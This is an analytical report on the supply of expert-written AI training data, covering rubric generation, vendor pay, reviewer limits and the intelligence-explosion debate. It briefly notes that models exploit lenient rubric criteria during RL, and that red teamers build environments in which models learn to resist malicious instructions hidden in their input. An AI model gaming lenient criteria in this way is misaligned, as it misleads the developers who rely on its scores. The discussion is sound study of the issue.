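Matching an expert's wording is a poor test of a rubric. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that generated rubrics lacked the fine clinical detail of human ones. But *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports that training a rubric-writing model with RL made its criteria less like experts' while barely changing how accurately the better answer could be identified with them. In creative and other open-ended writing, where answers don't have to be factually correct, *Writer-R1* (2026) found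 that answers revised using a small model's criteria scored as high as, or slightly higher than, answers revised using human-curated criteria.

### Making each expert hour go further

Developers can combine experts and models. An expert can write general instructions for a model to apply, or correct a model's drafts. Either way, the developer still needs the expert but gets more training material from each hour of the expert's work.

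In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tried the first approach in finance. Experts wrote guidance on evidence, calculations and how to allocate points, and screened a bank of 200 common tasks that models had drafted. For each new question, one model researched the correct figures and wrote a rubric. A model from a different developer reopened the sources and recalculated every value, and a program rejected rubrics that broke the rules. A person intervened only when the process failed.

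The table shows how many of the experts' own criteria appeared in the generated rubrics with the correct value, on three finance benchmarks.

| Benchmark | One request to a model | Expert-guided system |
|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | 32.5% | 60.8% |
| FrontierFinance | 32.9% | 40.7% |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 46.4% | 80.8% |

The guided rubrics also ranked answers more like the experts' rubrics did, though the improvement was smaller. On BigFinanceBench, excluding ties, guided and expert rubrics put about 81% of answer pairs in the same order, compared with 74% for rubrics generated with a single request. Three in-house analysts compared 45 pairs of rubrics without knowing their origin, and each preferred the generated ones overall. They had no reference answers to check against, so they may have been judging clarity more than accuracy. Some of the experts' rubrics also contained errors.

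The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the guidance, because the guided system could also search, calculate and revise. Removing the reviews cut the match on BigFinanceBench from 60.8% to 41.9%, while removing the bank of tasks cut it only to 56.0%. More computation and better checking may therefore account for much of the result. Lee and colleagues also didn't use the rubrics for training, which would have rewarded a model for exploiting their weaknesses.

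Correcting a model's draft is closer to what many contractors now do. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of training AI agents to behave safely, compared model-written rubrics with a version people had revised. Scores were broadly similar, but the revised rubrics were generally stricter, which suggests people mostly tightened criteria that were too vague or too easy to meet. This division of labor is useful because models exploit lenient criteria in RL.

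The time experts spend correcting AI drafts limits how much work the drafts can save. Suppose an expert needs ten hours to write a rubric from scratch, but two hours to check and correct one that a model drafted. The expert can finish at most five times as many rubrics, even if the drafts are free. Guidance that an expert writes once has no such limit, because the expert time per rubric falls as more rubrics use it. If the guidance takes 500 hours to write, it takes half an hour of expert time per rubric across 1,000 rubrics, and three minutes per rubric across 10,000.

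A reviewer can also become too trusting. In Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues' *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), an expert reviewed existing labels on 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews, keeping 1,333 labels, revising 92 and removing 10. People had made the original labels, and the expert had helped to curate them, so a high rate of approval was likely. But the expert still had to check every label to change 7% of them, and the counts don't show how many mistakes the expert missed because the existing label looked reasonable.

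Developers could also learn from what experts already write at work. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) derives criteria from the comments that experts leave in the margins of drafts. Models with the learned criteria predicted experts' comments better than models without them. A senior lawyer who marks up a junior's contract has already written such comments, so using them would take almost no extra expert time, provided that the firm will share the drafts.

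### Where replacement stops

The quality of synthetic data depends more on the checker than on the model that generates it. Suppose a model generates 1,000 tasks, of which 200 are sound and 800 are faulty. If a checker accepts 95% of the sound tasks (190) and 10% of the faulty ones (80), about 30% of the accepted tasks are faulty. If it accepted only 1% of the faulty tasks, that share would be about 4%. In mathematics and code, a program can come close to that lower error rate. For a legal brief or a treatment plan, the checker is usually another language model, and a developer would need experts to find out how often it accepts faulty tasks.

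Much of what experts know is also missing from the text models learn from. Transformer cites research taste and running large computing clusters as examples, and Lee and colleagues point out that financial institutions have their own rules about what evidence counts and which risks matter. A model can't reliably write a rubric for a standard it has never seen. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, a company that builds RL environments, told Transformer that the need for human expertise severely limits how fast anyone can make them. His company's environments train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in their input, and inventing attacks unfamiliar to current models takes people skilled at attacking them. McIntyre sells these environments, but his explanation is plausible.

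Checking can fail unnoticed when the model that writes the data and the model that judges it make the same mistakes. Banerjee and colleagues' judge agreed with its own majority verdict in about 90% of its votes, which shows consistency, not accuracy. If a judge were right 70% of the time, a majority of 31 votes would be right about 99% of the time if its errors were independent, but still only 70% of the time if it made the same error on every vote. Using a judge from another developer, as Lee and colleagues did, should help, but models that learned from much of the same web text, or from each other's answers, may still make the same mistakes.

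Experts can detect such errors by checking a random sample of tasks. Estimating an error rate of about 5% to within one percentage point takes a sample of roughly 1,800, whether the developer has generated 50,000 tasks or five million. At an hour per task, checking that many for each of the 923 occupations in the US Labor Department's catalog would take about 1.7 million hours, or 3% of the expert time that developers now buy in a year. Correcting the errors could take much longer, especially if the experts find that a model's tasks are wrong across a whole field.

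## Is expert time becoming scarce?

Data vendors can still hire people with most kinds of professional knowledge, and some vendors have cut pay for general work. They have more trouble finding experts who can turn their knowledge into usable tasks, and managers who can maintain quality across thousands of those tasks. Some small specialties have too few qualified people, but that doesn't seem to be the usual problem.

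### Three kinds of shortage

A vendor that complains of an expert shortage could be short of any of three groups. The table shows how each shortage should affect contractors' pay, delivery times and the price of a finished task.

| What is short | Contractors' pay | Delays | Task prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | Rises across the profession | Projects wait for staff | Rise along with pay |
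| People who can write usable tasks | Rises for proven task writers, but not for their colleagues | Projects start on time, but reviewers reject much of the work | Rise faster than average pay |
| Managers and reviewers | Stays flat or falls | Drafts wait for review, and vendors turn down orders | Rise while contractors' pay doesn't, or quality drops |

The remedies differ too. A vendor short of physicians can attract some from other work by paying more. Higher pay is less useful for teaching physicians to write tasks that a model fails for a medical reason rather than because the prompt is ambiguous.

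### What vendors and contractors report

One founder told Barber and Denain that "finding the experts isn't that hard" and that the hard part is management and quality control. Another founder said only the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality was limiting the company's revenue. A researcher at a newer AI developer said people who can oversee the work are hard to find.

Peter McIntyre of Trajectory Labs, whose environments depend on red teamers (people skilled at attacking models), told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire."

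Both companies would benefit from being believed, since calling quality control the hard part advertises a vendor's management and calling specialists rare advertises its recruits. The two accounts are also compatible, since attacking language models is a small, new trade, while many thousands of people have worked as financial analysts. McIntyre himself raised the problem of quality, warning that anyone who builds environments too quickly will "just produce slop."

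Mercor's Brendan Foody claims the largest shortfall, putting developers' demand at three to four times what Mercor can supply, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article that draws on Fast Company. Yet Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that Mercor says it accepts only 1 to 2% of applicants, and that those who can't get a contract include people with PhDs and experience of AI training. A company short of qualified people would be unlikely to reject so many applicants unless few of them could write good tasks, and it isn't clear that Mercor's automated interview can identify the ones who can.

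Vendors have also staffed unusual projects quickly. In its early days, Mercor found about 25 mathematics Olympiad medalists within 24 hours, according to TBPN Digest's (2025) summary of an interview with Foody. Handshake's chief executive, Garrett Lord, told The Verge that demand exceeded his company's capacity. But the strain he described in *Feeding the machine* was in Handshake's own offices, where the AI business had grown from three employees to 150 in five months and was running out of desks.

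Contractors more often describe a shortage of work. iFeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes Katya, a writer who joined a Mercor project on which several hundred people were writing prompts, model answers and criteria. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. Breaking Even This Week, a newsletter that analyzes contractors' online posts, found complaints of empty task queues in 15.7% of posts about Alignerr, Labelbox's platform for experts. People with grievances post more than satisfied ones, so that percentage is a poor measure of how many contractors are idle.

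Some contractors can be idle while demand for experts goes unmet. A developer may want maritime lawyers in a week when only physicists are free. Contractors may also be idle because there are too few managers to prepare projects for them.

### When reviewers are the limit

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a formula that describes the quality-control problem well, although the paper is about work in general. The share of output that gets checked is

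checked share = m + (1 − m) × V/(κG)

up to a maximum of 1. G is the number of drafts, V is the reviewers' available hours, κ is the hours of human checking per draft, and m is the share of checking that software can do.

Suppose contractors write 1,000 drafts a week, each draft needs two hours of human checking, and reviewers have 1,000 hours. If software handles a fifth of all checking and reviewers do half of the rest, 60% of the checking gets done (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). If contractors double their output and the vendor hires no more reviewers, reviewers can do only a quarter of the human checking, and the total falls to 40%. Adding contractors or speeding them up would then mostly add unchecked tasks.

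Reviewing capacity can grow quickly, though. Gan's example is ICLR, a machine-learning conference that reviewed 1,565 papers in 2019 and 19,474 in 2026. The number of reviews per paper has stayed near four since 2021. From 2025, the conference managed this partly by requiring each submission to have an author who was registered to review. The average review fell from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, and reviewers' confidence in their judgments fell from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale. These declines are modest for such rapid growth, but neither figure measures whether the reviews were right.

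Vendors could have contractors check one another's tasks, as in a blind solve. Vendors short of reviewers would then need more expert hours instead.

### Has pay risen for the same work?

Vendors don't publish what they paid for the same kind of task in 2023 and in 2026, so the evidence is limited to reports about single projects and company averages. The clearest reported change is a pay cut at Mercor. Ngo (2025), in *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, relays a Business Insider report that Mercor ended a project called Musen, which paid $21 an hour, in November 2025 and offered its contractors a similar one, Nova, at $16. More than 5,000 people worked on Musen at its peak, according to Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. A Mercor spokesperson called the information inaccurate but wouldn't say which details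 were wrong. Business Insider also reported that pay was falling across the industry.

Other reports of pay cuts are weaker. Breaking Even This Week cites a December 2025 investigation reporting that effective pay on Outlier, Scale's platform for contractors, fell from about $50 an hour to about $20. According to the job board aitrainer.work, Outlier contractors report mid-project pay cuts of 30 to 50%.

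A client can also cut pay without lowering the rate. A communications specialist told Bianet that her project's client sharply reduced the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce tripled at the same time, so the client wasn't short of applicants even on worse terms.

Average hourly pay at Mercor, by contrast, has risen. The company earlier disclosed an average of $85. In September 2026, Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟* reported an average of about $105, Mercor's page for experts listed $111, and Foody gave a figure of about $125.

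| Work | Earlier pay per hour | Later pay per hour | Change | Source of later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General project at Mercor | $21 | $16 (November 2025) | −24% | Ngo |
| Outlier, effective pay | about $50 | about $20 (December 2025) | −60% | Breaking Even This Week |
| Mercor, all contractors | $85 | $105–$125 (September 2026) | +24% to +47% | Al Bayan; Dagens PS |

The rise in Mercor's average hourly pay doesn't necessarily mean anyone got a raise. Suppose 30,000 contractors average $85 an hour and work equal hours. If 5,000 who earn $21 an hour leave, the average for the rest is about $98. A shift from general work toward medicine and law could therefore account for much of the increase.

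Mercor also bought far more hours over this period. Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026) reported in February that Mercor's contractors earned over $1.5 million a day. By July they earned $4 million a day, according to Mercor. At average hourly pay of $85 in February and $105 to $125 in July, that is about 18,000 paid hours a day, rising to between 32,000 and 38,000. Hours roughly doubled while average pay rose by less than half, even before allowing for the change in who was working.

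Pay for a few specialists is very high. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reports offers of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, while Mercor advertises $60 to $150 for lawyers. Surge has advertised $300 to $500 for investment bankers, double or triple what Project Mercury paid in 2025, but Mercor advertises $60 to $180 for finance experts. A shortage of good task writers would produce such wide gaps within a profession, but so could differences in seniority, since a partner costs more than an associate at any job. Most recruits may also receive less than the advertised maximum.

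A weak job market has probably held pay down. Fortune (2026) describes the growth of skilled gig work as a response to insecure professional employment, and Katya turned to Mercor after AI took over much of her work in content marketing. AI can add to the supply of contractors by displacing professionals, but mainly from work that models already do fairly well, where new training tasks are likely to be least valuable.

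### How many hours could physicians supply?

Medicine is a useful test because physicians are expensive, busy and hard to replace. The United States has about a million of them. We assume in the table that participants work five hours a week for 45 weeks a year, and that each finished task takes 10 hours. The participation rates are guesses.

| Share taking part | Physicians | Hours a year | Tasks a year |
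|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 1.1 million | about 110,000 |
| 2% | 20,000 | 4.5 million | 450,000 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 11.3 million | 1.1 million |

Even the amount in the lowest row would cover an order for 100,000 rubrics, the size people in the industry describe for a single training run. HealthBench used only 262 physicians, and they came from 60 countries, so the supply is not limited to American physicians.

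Developers might run out of money before they run out of physicians. At $180 an hour, the middle of the range Mercor advertises to doctors, 4.5 million hours would cost $810 million in pay. If vendors kept 35% of what they billed, developers would pay about $1.25 billion, or 18% of what they now spend with data vendors. Participation of 2% is plausible at that pay. One physician, Arshom Foroutan, told Fast Company that his hourly pay at Mercor matches his pay as a doctor, so others could work a few evening hours without taking a cut in their hourly pay.

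The estimated supply is much smaller if it counts only physicians who can write usable tasks. If one physician in five can write tasks that pass review, the 2% row yields 90,000 usable tasks, which is fewer than one large order. Medicine would then have a shortage of task writers even though the country has a million physicians.

Small specialties can run short of people. If 2% of the 500 practitioners in a subspecialty participate, those 10 people complete 225 tasks a year. At that rate, collecting 2,000 tasks would take almost nine years. To finish in one year, a vendor would have to recruit nearly a fifth of the specialty, and those physicians would have good reason to ask for very high pay. Red teamers who can defeat the newest models may be in a similar position.

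### Better models use up tasks faster

Experts have to keep replacing tasks as models learn to pass them, sometimes in little more than a year. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems by mathematicians. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

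The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI, which runs it, corrected the problem set in June 2026 and cut it from 50 problems to 43. An error in an answer key can cause a right answer to be marked wrong, so some of the rise may come from the corrections.

If the versions were comparable, models went from failing 95% of the problems to failing 2.4% in about 14 months. At that pace, models would solve about 96% of the remaining problems each year. If training tasks went out of date at the same rate, the stock equation implies that a developer adding a million tasks a year would have only 1.04 million useful ones, about half as many as at a rate of 50%.

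That is probably near the worst case. Mathematics suits RL unusually well, and a model can solve a problem once but still fail it often enough to learn from it. As models improve, they also start to occasionally solve problems that were too hard to train on, which makes those problems useful for training.

On a smaller scale, the need for experts can also fall outside mathematics. According to Al Bayan, Carolina Pérez Sands, a speech and language consultant who worked with Mercor, said the model learned so fast from her corrections that within weeks it depended less on her expertise. Demand for her hours fell because the work succeeded, so her case doesn't suggest that expert time is becoming scarce.

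### Who can still write a hard problem?

Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Surge, writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years. According to Dagens PS, he then enters them into the latest version of ChatGPT and gets the answer within half an hour. If a working mathematician misjudges difficulty this badly, fewer people can write problems that are hard enough, and those who can will have to discard more drafts.

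Discarded drafts can matter more than the hourly rate. Suppose a draft takes four hours to write and is usable only if the model fails it. Each usable problem then takes eight hours of expert time if the model fails half the drafts, and 40 hours if it fails one in ten.

Writing tasks based on professional work may not require such rare talent. Alex Ratner, chief executive of the data company Snorkel AI, told The Verge that models can solve complex one-off coding challenges but struggle with more basic engineering work without close supervision. An ordinary engineer who knows the awkward parts of the job could still write tasks that models fail. Barber and Denain's interviewees valued long experience with current models, and one thought that a heavy user of an AI coding tool might judge the limits of models better than an AI researcher. Vendors can teach some of what people learn from that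 experience, unlike a talent for research mathematics.

In June 2025, Foody said that models could quickly master any test once it existed, so the bottleneck had become building tests and environments in new fields. According to TBPN Digest, this was shifting demand from academics to consultants, doctors, lawyers and bankers.

AI tools could help experts write more per hour. In the example above, a tool that cut drafting from four hours to one would reduce the expert time needed for a usable problem from 40 hours to 10, still more than the original eight. Vendors have published little about how much time such tools save, so the expert time needed per usable problem could rise or fall overall.

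The same tools also let contractors submit a model's work as their own. Better models make this fraud easier and the text harder to tell from an expert's. A vendor can get more drafts from the same people but need more reviewers to check which drafts contain any human expertise.

### Will fewer junior jobs mean fewer experts later?

Many professionals learn to judge work by doing it badly first. Gan's model separates execution (producing a first version) from evaluation (deciding whether it is right). If AI takes over the execution that juniors do, there could be fewer people able to evaluate work by the time those juniors would have become senior.

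The number of senior evaluators, E, changes each year according to

E(t+1) = (1 − d)E(t) + μN(t − k)

Here d is the fraction who leave each year, N(t − k) is the number of novices who entered k years earlier, and μ converts novices into new seniors. In a separate equation, evaluation skill fades over time and grows with the execution work a person has done. A fall in junior work can therefore reduce both the number of seniors and their skill at evaluation.

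The number of seniors stays the same for k years, then falls slowly toward a lower level because only a small part of the senior workforce turns over each year. Gan illustrates this with delays (k) of 6, 10 and 15 years and an annual departure rate of 3.3%. If the disruption began in 2022, the decline would start around 2028, 2032 or 2037 and be half complete about 21 years later.

If junior hiring fell by 20% in 2022 and never recovered, and becoming senior takes 10 years, the number of senior evaluators would stay the same until 2032. It would be about 3% lower in 2037 and about 10% lower in the early 2050s. The decline would start too late to affect the supply of expert data this decade.

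These results depend on Gan's untested assumptions that entry-level work declines, that judgment comes from practice at execution, and that some evaluation will always need people. If juniors can learn just as well by correcting an AI's drafts, the loss of skill need not happen.

The evidence for the early steps is mixed. Gan had a language model score 19,265 descriptions of job tasks by how much execution they involve. White-collar occupations that involve more execution have grown more slowly since 2012, with no detectable change in that pattern after 2022. The pattern largely reflects differences between broad groups of occupations. A separate test found no extra fall in young workers' employment in execution-heavy jobs. It could have detected an effect of about 0.8 percentage points, but it didn't measure hiring or include people who never enter an occupation.

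Other researchers have found a change in hiring. Gan cites Hosseini and Lichtinger, who studied the records of about 65 million American workers. At companies that had advertised for people to integrate generative AI, junior employment fell by about 9% relative to other companies within six quarters, mostly because the companies that advertised hired more slowly. Gan also cites research suggesting that remote work explains much of the apparent link between AI and early-career hiring.

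A fall in junior hiring would bring data vendors more applicants now, including the recent graduates with advanced degrees whom Bianet describes on these platforms. In the 2030s and later, however, vendors would have fewer people to recruit who had spent ten years learning what good work looks like.

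## Would a shortage of expert data slow or stop an intelligence explosion?

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems take over the work of improving AI, and each better system speeds up the next improvement without more hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* counts better training data among those improvements, along with better architectures and training methods. Such an explosion wouldn't have to wait for new chip factories, but if it needed expert data, its speed would be limited by how quickly human experts could produce that data.

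Both sides of the debate expect a shortage of expert data to cause some delay. They disagree about whether the delay would last months or decades, and about whether progress would still speed up.

### The case for a long delay

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems get good at what they can practice, and that developers lack the material for them to practice most jobs. The web is full of writing about work but rarely contains the work itself. Code on GitHub is the main exception, and nobody has a similar record of people closing a funding round. Reed compares training on descriptions of a job to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

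Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, today's AI coding ability would have taken tens of billions of hours of labor. At the roughly 54 million hours of expert work that developers now buy each year, even 10 billion would take 185 years. He thinks most fields are now in the position coding would have been in without the internet.

Reed argues that learning methods that need less data, the usual reply to worries about a shortage, don't help when the relevant data doesn't exist. He also doubts that AI systems could simulate the missing data, because a system that doesn't understand a job can't tell whether its simulation resembles the job. Even in coding, he says, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the SWE-bench test. Some information, such as what customers will pay for a product that nobody has sold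 yet, doesn't exist until people act. An AI system improving itself in isolation would therefore score better on tests without becoming much more useful in practice.

Reed's essay is about how soon AI becomes superhuman in every field once it can do AI research. He made a stronger claim to Transformer, that AI research itself depends on skills nobody has recorded. He said that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, developers would need months of recordings, and the first attempt to train on them would fail. Delays like these could lengthen the process by several years. But chipmaking is a poor example, because a software explosion uses existing chips. A better example is AI companies' own research, where the experts work in the same building as the people collecting the data.

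Dwarkesh Patel of the Dwarkesh Podcast (a different Patel from Kourabi's co-author) made a broader argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* in June 2026. He argued that RL teaches a model nothing on tasks it always fails, so developers first need huge numbers of expert examples in every field. He thinks teaching each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

He contrasts this with how people learn. A person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while a frontier model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions. That is 50,000 times as many at 10 trillion tokens and a million times as many at 200 trillion. Models therefore have lower sample efficiency, meaning they learn less from each example.

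Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, but Patel calculates that even an infinitely large one would need only about ten times less. In a scaling law like the one described earlier, the terms for model size and data are of similar size when a developer divides compute well between them. Making the model infinitely large reduces the size term to zero, so the data term can grow to about 1.8 times its old value at the same loss. With the data exponent of 0.28 from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, the data needed falls by a factor of 1.8^(1/0.28), or about 8.

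Most of those tokens are web text, so the gap doesn't show how many expert hours it takes to teach a model a new skill. Training on a couple of thousand expert-written tasks has noticeably improved existing models. Patel's point that people need far fewer examples still applies, because an accountant doesn't have to practice each of 2,000 tasks hundreds of times.

DePue calls data coverage the binding constraint on automating the economy. He believes models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at programming if their training data covered those fields equally well. He also expects the last pieces of data to be the most valuable. If a model can do 19 of a job's 20 tasks, the employer still needs a person, so data for the twentieth could be worth more than data for any of the others.

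DePue describes how fast today's methods could spread through the economy, and says this doesn't depend on AI improving itself. He could be right about accountants even if AI research accelerated.

### Three phases and three kinds of shortage

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, published the most detailed reply in September 2026. He distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. In a shortage of quantity, a developer needs more of the kind of data it already has, such as coding tasks of the same difficulty. In a shortage of quality, it needs better examples of the same skills. In a shortage of coverage, it has no data on some skills.

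Davidson then asks when each shortage could matter. He considers three successive phases: AI catching up with people at AI research, the software intelligence explosion, and broad deployment, in which AI learns the rest of the economy's jobs. The table summarizes his conclusions.

| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Already reduces the gains from larger pre-training runs | Already reduces the gains from larger pre-training runs | May require new data for much of the research process |
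| Software intelligence explosion | Not significant | Harder to improve above the level of the best human data | Human-made data loses relevance as AI invents new methods |
| Broad deployment | Short delay | Short delay | Short delay |

Davidson concedes that there is plenty of code to train on but little data that demonstrates good research judgment, and that RL on one kind of task still seems to transfer poorly to others. If that continues, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build RL environments for most of what researchers do. He thinks this could significantly delay the automation of AI research, and so the start of any intelligence explosion.

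He dates the start of the explosion to when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. By his rough estimate, AI systems and people together would then supply ten times as much research labor as people alone. If labor accounts for half of software progress, the pace of that progress would rise by a factor of 10^0.5, or about three. People would still be contributing then, so developers could keep buying expert data through the early part of the explosion.

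Data shortages haven't stopped AI from speeding up research so far. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) recounts that the evaluation group METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier. METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* Outsiders can't check the estimate because it relies on Anthropic's private data. Good training data is also easiest to make for well-scoped tasks, so fast progress on them doesn't contradict Reed's claim about research judgment.

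### Does software progress need more data?

Davidson dismisses the concern that developers will have too little data. People forecast an intelligence explosion by extrapolating past gains in software efficiency, and if those gains continue, developers will need less compute and less data to reach any given capability. Researchers can also reuse one dataset across many experiments, so running more experiments doesn't require more data. And a company with a fixed number of chips couldn't train on ever-larger datasets even if it had them.

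Past efficiency gains may have come partly from better data. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and better data accounts for two-thirds of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Better algorithms alone would then cut the compute by a factor of only 3^(1/3), or about 1.44, each year. Anyone who extrapolates the full factor of three is assuming that developers will keep finding better data as fast as before. Davidson acknowledges that a large share of the measured gains may have come from better data, and that forecasts including his own would then be too aggressive if better data became much harder to find.

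However, data can improve without more experts. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study that Patel ran with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, comparing public datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. Data explained more of the progress in pre-training than architecture did. But the datasets had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers can work on without expertise in medicine or law. AI systems that could do machine-learning research could presumably do that work too.

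This supports Davidson's argument about pre-training, but experts contribute mostly to post-training, which the study didn't cover. Filtering human writing also can't produce data better than the best of that writing.

How much this matters depends on r, roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates by itself only if r is above 1. Davidson considers a related problem, that some new algorithms help only in larger training runs, and classes it as a compute bottleneck. He says that if algorithms would have improved half as fast without growth in compute, the estimate of r should be halved, which could well prevent an explosion.

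The same calculation applies to data. Suppose past trends imply an r of 1.4, and half of the efficiency gains came from human-made data. If those gains end and nothing replaces them, r falls to about 0.7 and progress doesn't accelerate. If AI can keep producing the gains at a higher but constant cost, r stays at 1.4 and progress takes longer. Davidson expects AI to produce them, and much of his case depends on that assumption.

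### Could AI learn from as little data as people do?

Much of the demand for experts would disappear if a model could learn a job from as few examples as a person does. Human brains prove that such learning is possible. Davidson expects AI researchers in a data center to find a comparable method, and sees four ways it could happen:

- better training algorithms
- models that learn a job while doing it, without changes to their weights
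- synthetic data that gets more out of a few real examples
- an entirely new approach to machine learning.

He argues that a method discovered on digital tasks would work elsewhere, because learning methods transfer much better than trained models. The AlphaZero method learned both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, was first used for text and now also handles images, sound and robot control. Developers could test for such transfer by refining a method on mathematics and code, then seeing how quickly it learns a computer game or a specialist accounting program.

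The argument is persuasive about what would happen once the method is found, but AI systems that still need thousands of examples per skill would have to find it, and whether they could is in dispute. As a reader of Forethought's newsletter pointed out, good research judgment requires learning from a small number of recent results, because the field keeps changing. If AI can't do that, it may need human-level sample efficiency before it can discover how to achieve it.

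Davidson argues that AI can have much worse judgment than people and still match them overall, because it has many more copies, works faster and knows more. It could also compensate by constantly checking its work and thinking for longer. But all of this uses compute, and the supply of chips is fixed in a software explosion.

In June 2026, Patel left open whether inefficient learners could solve the remaining research problems. By November he had decided that they could, and he now expects superintelligence by 2030. He changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of the best-known open problems in the field. Patel thinks AI research is similar, because it rewards persistence and combining known ideas, and a program can measure whether a new method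 trains better models. The philosopher Toby Ord finds little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where developers mostly care whether a method works and have made great progress without much new theory.

That reply is convincing for improvements to existing methods, because such improvements are easy to measure. It is less convincing for a new way of learning, which might look worse than current methods until researchers had spent years developing it.

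Reed also argues that AI researchers cut off from the world would have no realistic set of problems on which to compare learning methods. Patel suggests measures that don't require experts, such as how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These might identify a good general learner, but they wouldn't provide it with specialist knowledge, such as how hospitals buy equipment.

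There is also no clear trend in the sample efficiency of training to extrapolate. Patel doubts in his June essay that it has improved much in recent years, and Davidson says it is unclear how much it has. Davidson's case therefore depends on several routes being open at once. He made a similar argument about computing power in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which says that a bottleneck prevents an explosion only if it blocks every route.

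How reassuring it is to have four routes depends on whether they could fail for the same reason. If each has a 40% chance of working, independently of the others, there is an 87% chance that at least one works. If they all depend on AI researchers having good judgment, they may succeed or fail together, and the chance that at least one works could be close to 40%.

### Above the level of the best human data

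Developers can improve poor data by filtering it or hiring better experts. Once a model's training data is as good as the best human work, neither helps much. Davidson calls this level the human-quality ceiling and admits the idea is vague. To improve beyond it, AI has to produce better work than any in its training data. A model can do this by thinking about a problem for a long time. The next model then trains on the result and learns to reach the same answer quickly.

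The ceiling applies more to demonstrations than to tasks. An expert can write a problem that no person can solve, provided someone or something can check the answer. For example, a mathematician can often verify a proof without being able to find it. So experts could still be useful after models surpass them, though less so in fields where checking an answer is as hard as producing one.

Davidson expects progress to slow at the ceiling but argues that it can still accelerate, because the lack of better human data makes every step above the ceiling harder by about the same factor. In his example, this lengthens the time to reach somewhat superhuman AI from four months to six, and the further time to reach superintelligence from one month to one and a half.

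Suppose successive improvements of equal size would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months without a shortage of expert data, each taking two-thirds as long as the one before. If the shortage makes each improvement take 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and each still takes two-thirds as long as the one before.

The conclusion fails if the added difficulty grows. In every row of the table, the data problem multiplies the first step by 1.5, and in the last three rows that multiplier rises with each step.

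| Data problem | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 8 months | 5.3 months | 25 months |
| Multiplier stays at 1.5 | 18 | 12 | 8 | 38 |
| Multiplier grows 20% per step | 18 | 14.4 | 11.5 | 44 |
| Multiplier grows 50% per step | 18 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
| Multiplier grows 80% per step | 18 | 21.6 | 25.9 | 66 |

At 50%, the growing difficulty cancels the acceleration, because 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. Above that, each step takes longer than the last. Davidson would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long, but in the 50% row they do.

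He gives no measurements to show that the multiplier would stay constant. It could easily grow, because as AI moves further beyond human ability, people can check less of its work and its mistakes may accumulate in the training data. Demonstrations could also take more compute to produce. If a model needs 10 long attempts to produce one example better than its usual work, and its successor needs 15, the compute used for attempts rises by half. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues more generally that friction will break the self-improvement loop, and forecasts progress closer to linear than exponential. The row of equal steps is a simple version of that forecast.

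The difficulty could also change in the other direction. Davidson points out that better data may get gradually harder to find as its quality approaches the ceiling. In that case, the 12-, 8- and 5.3-month steps would already reflect rising difficulty, which would stop rising once AI passed the ceiling. If the rising difficulty had been adding 10% to each successive step, the next two steps would take 3.2 and 2.0 months instead of 3.6 and 2.4. He thinks this is less likely, because copying what experts know seems to differ in kind from creating something better.

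He also notes that training data has been approaching the level of top experts in many fields for some time. If software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect of the ceiling is probably small. But developers have also been spending far more on data and compute, which could hide a slowdown.

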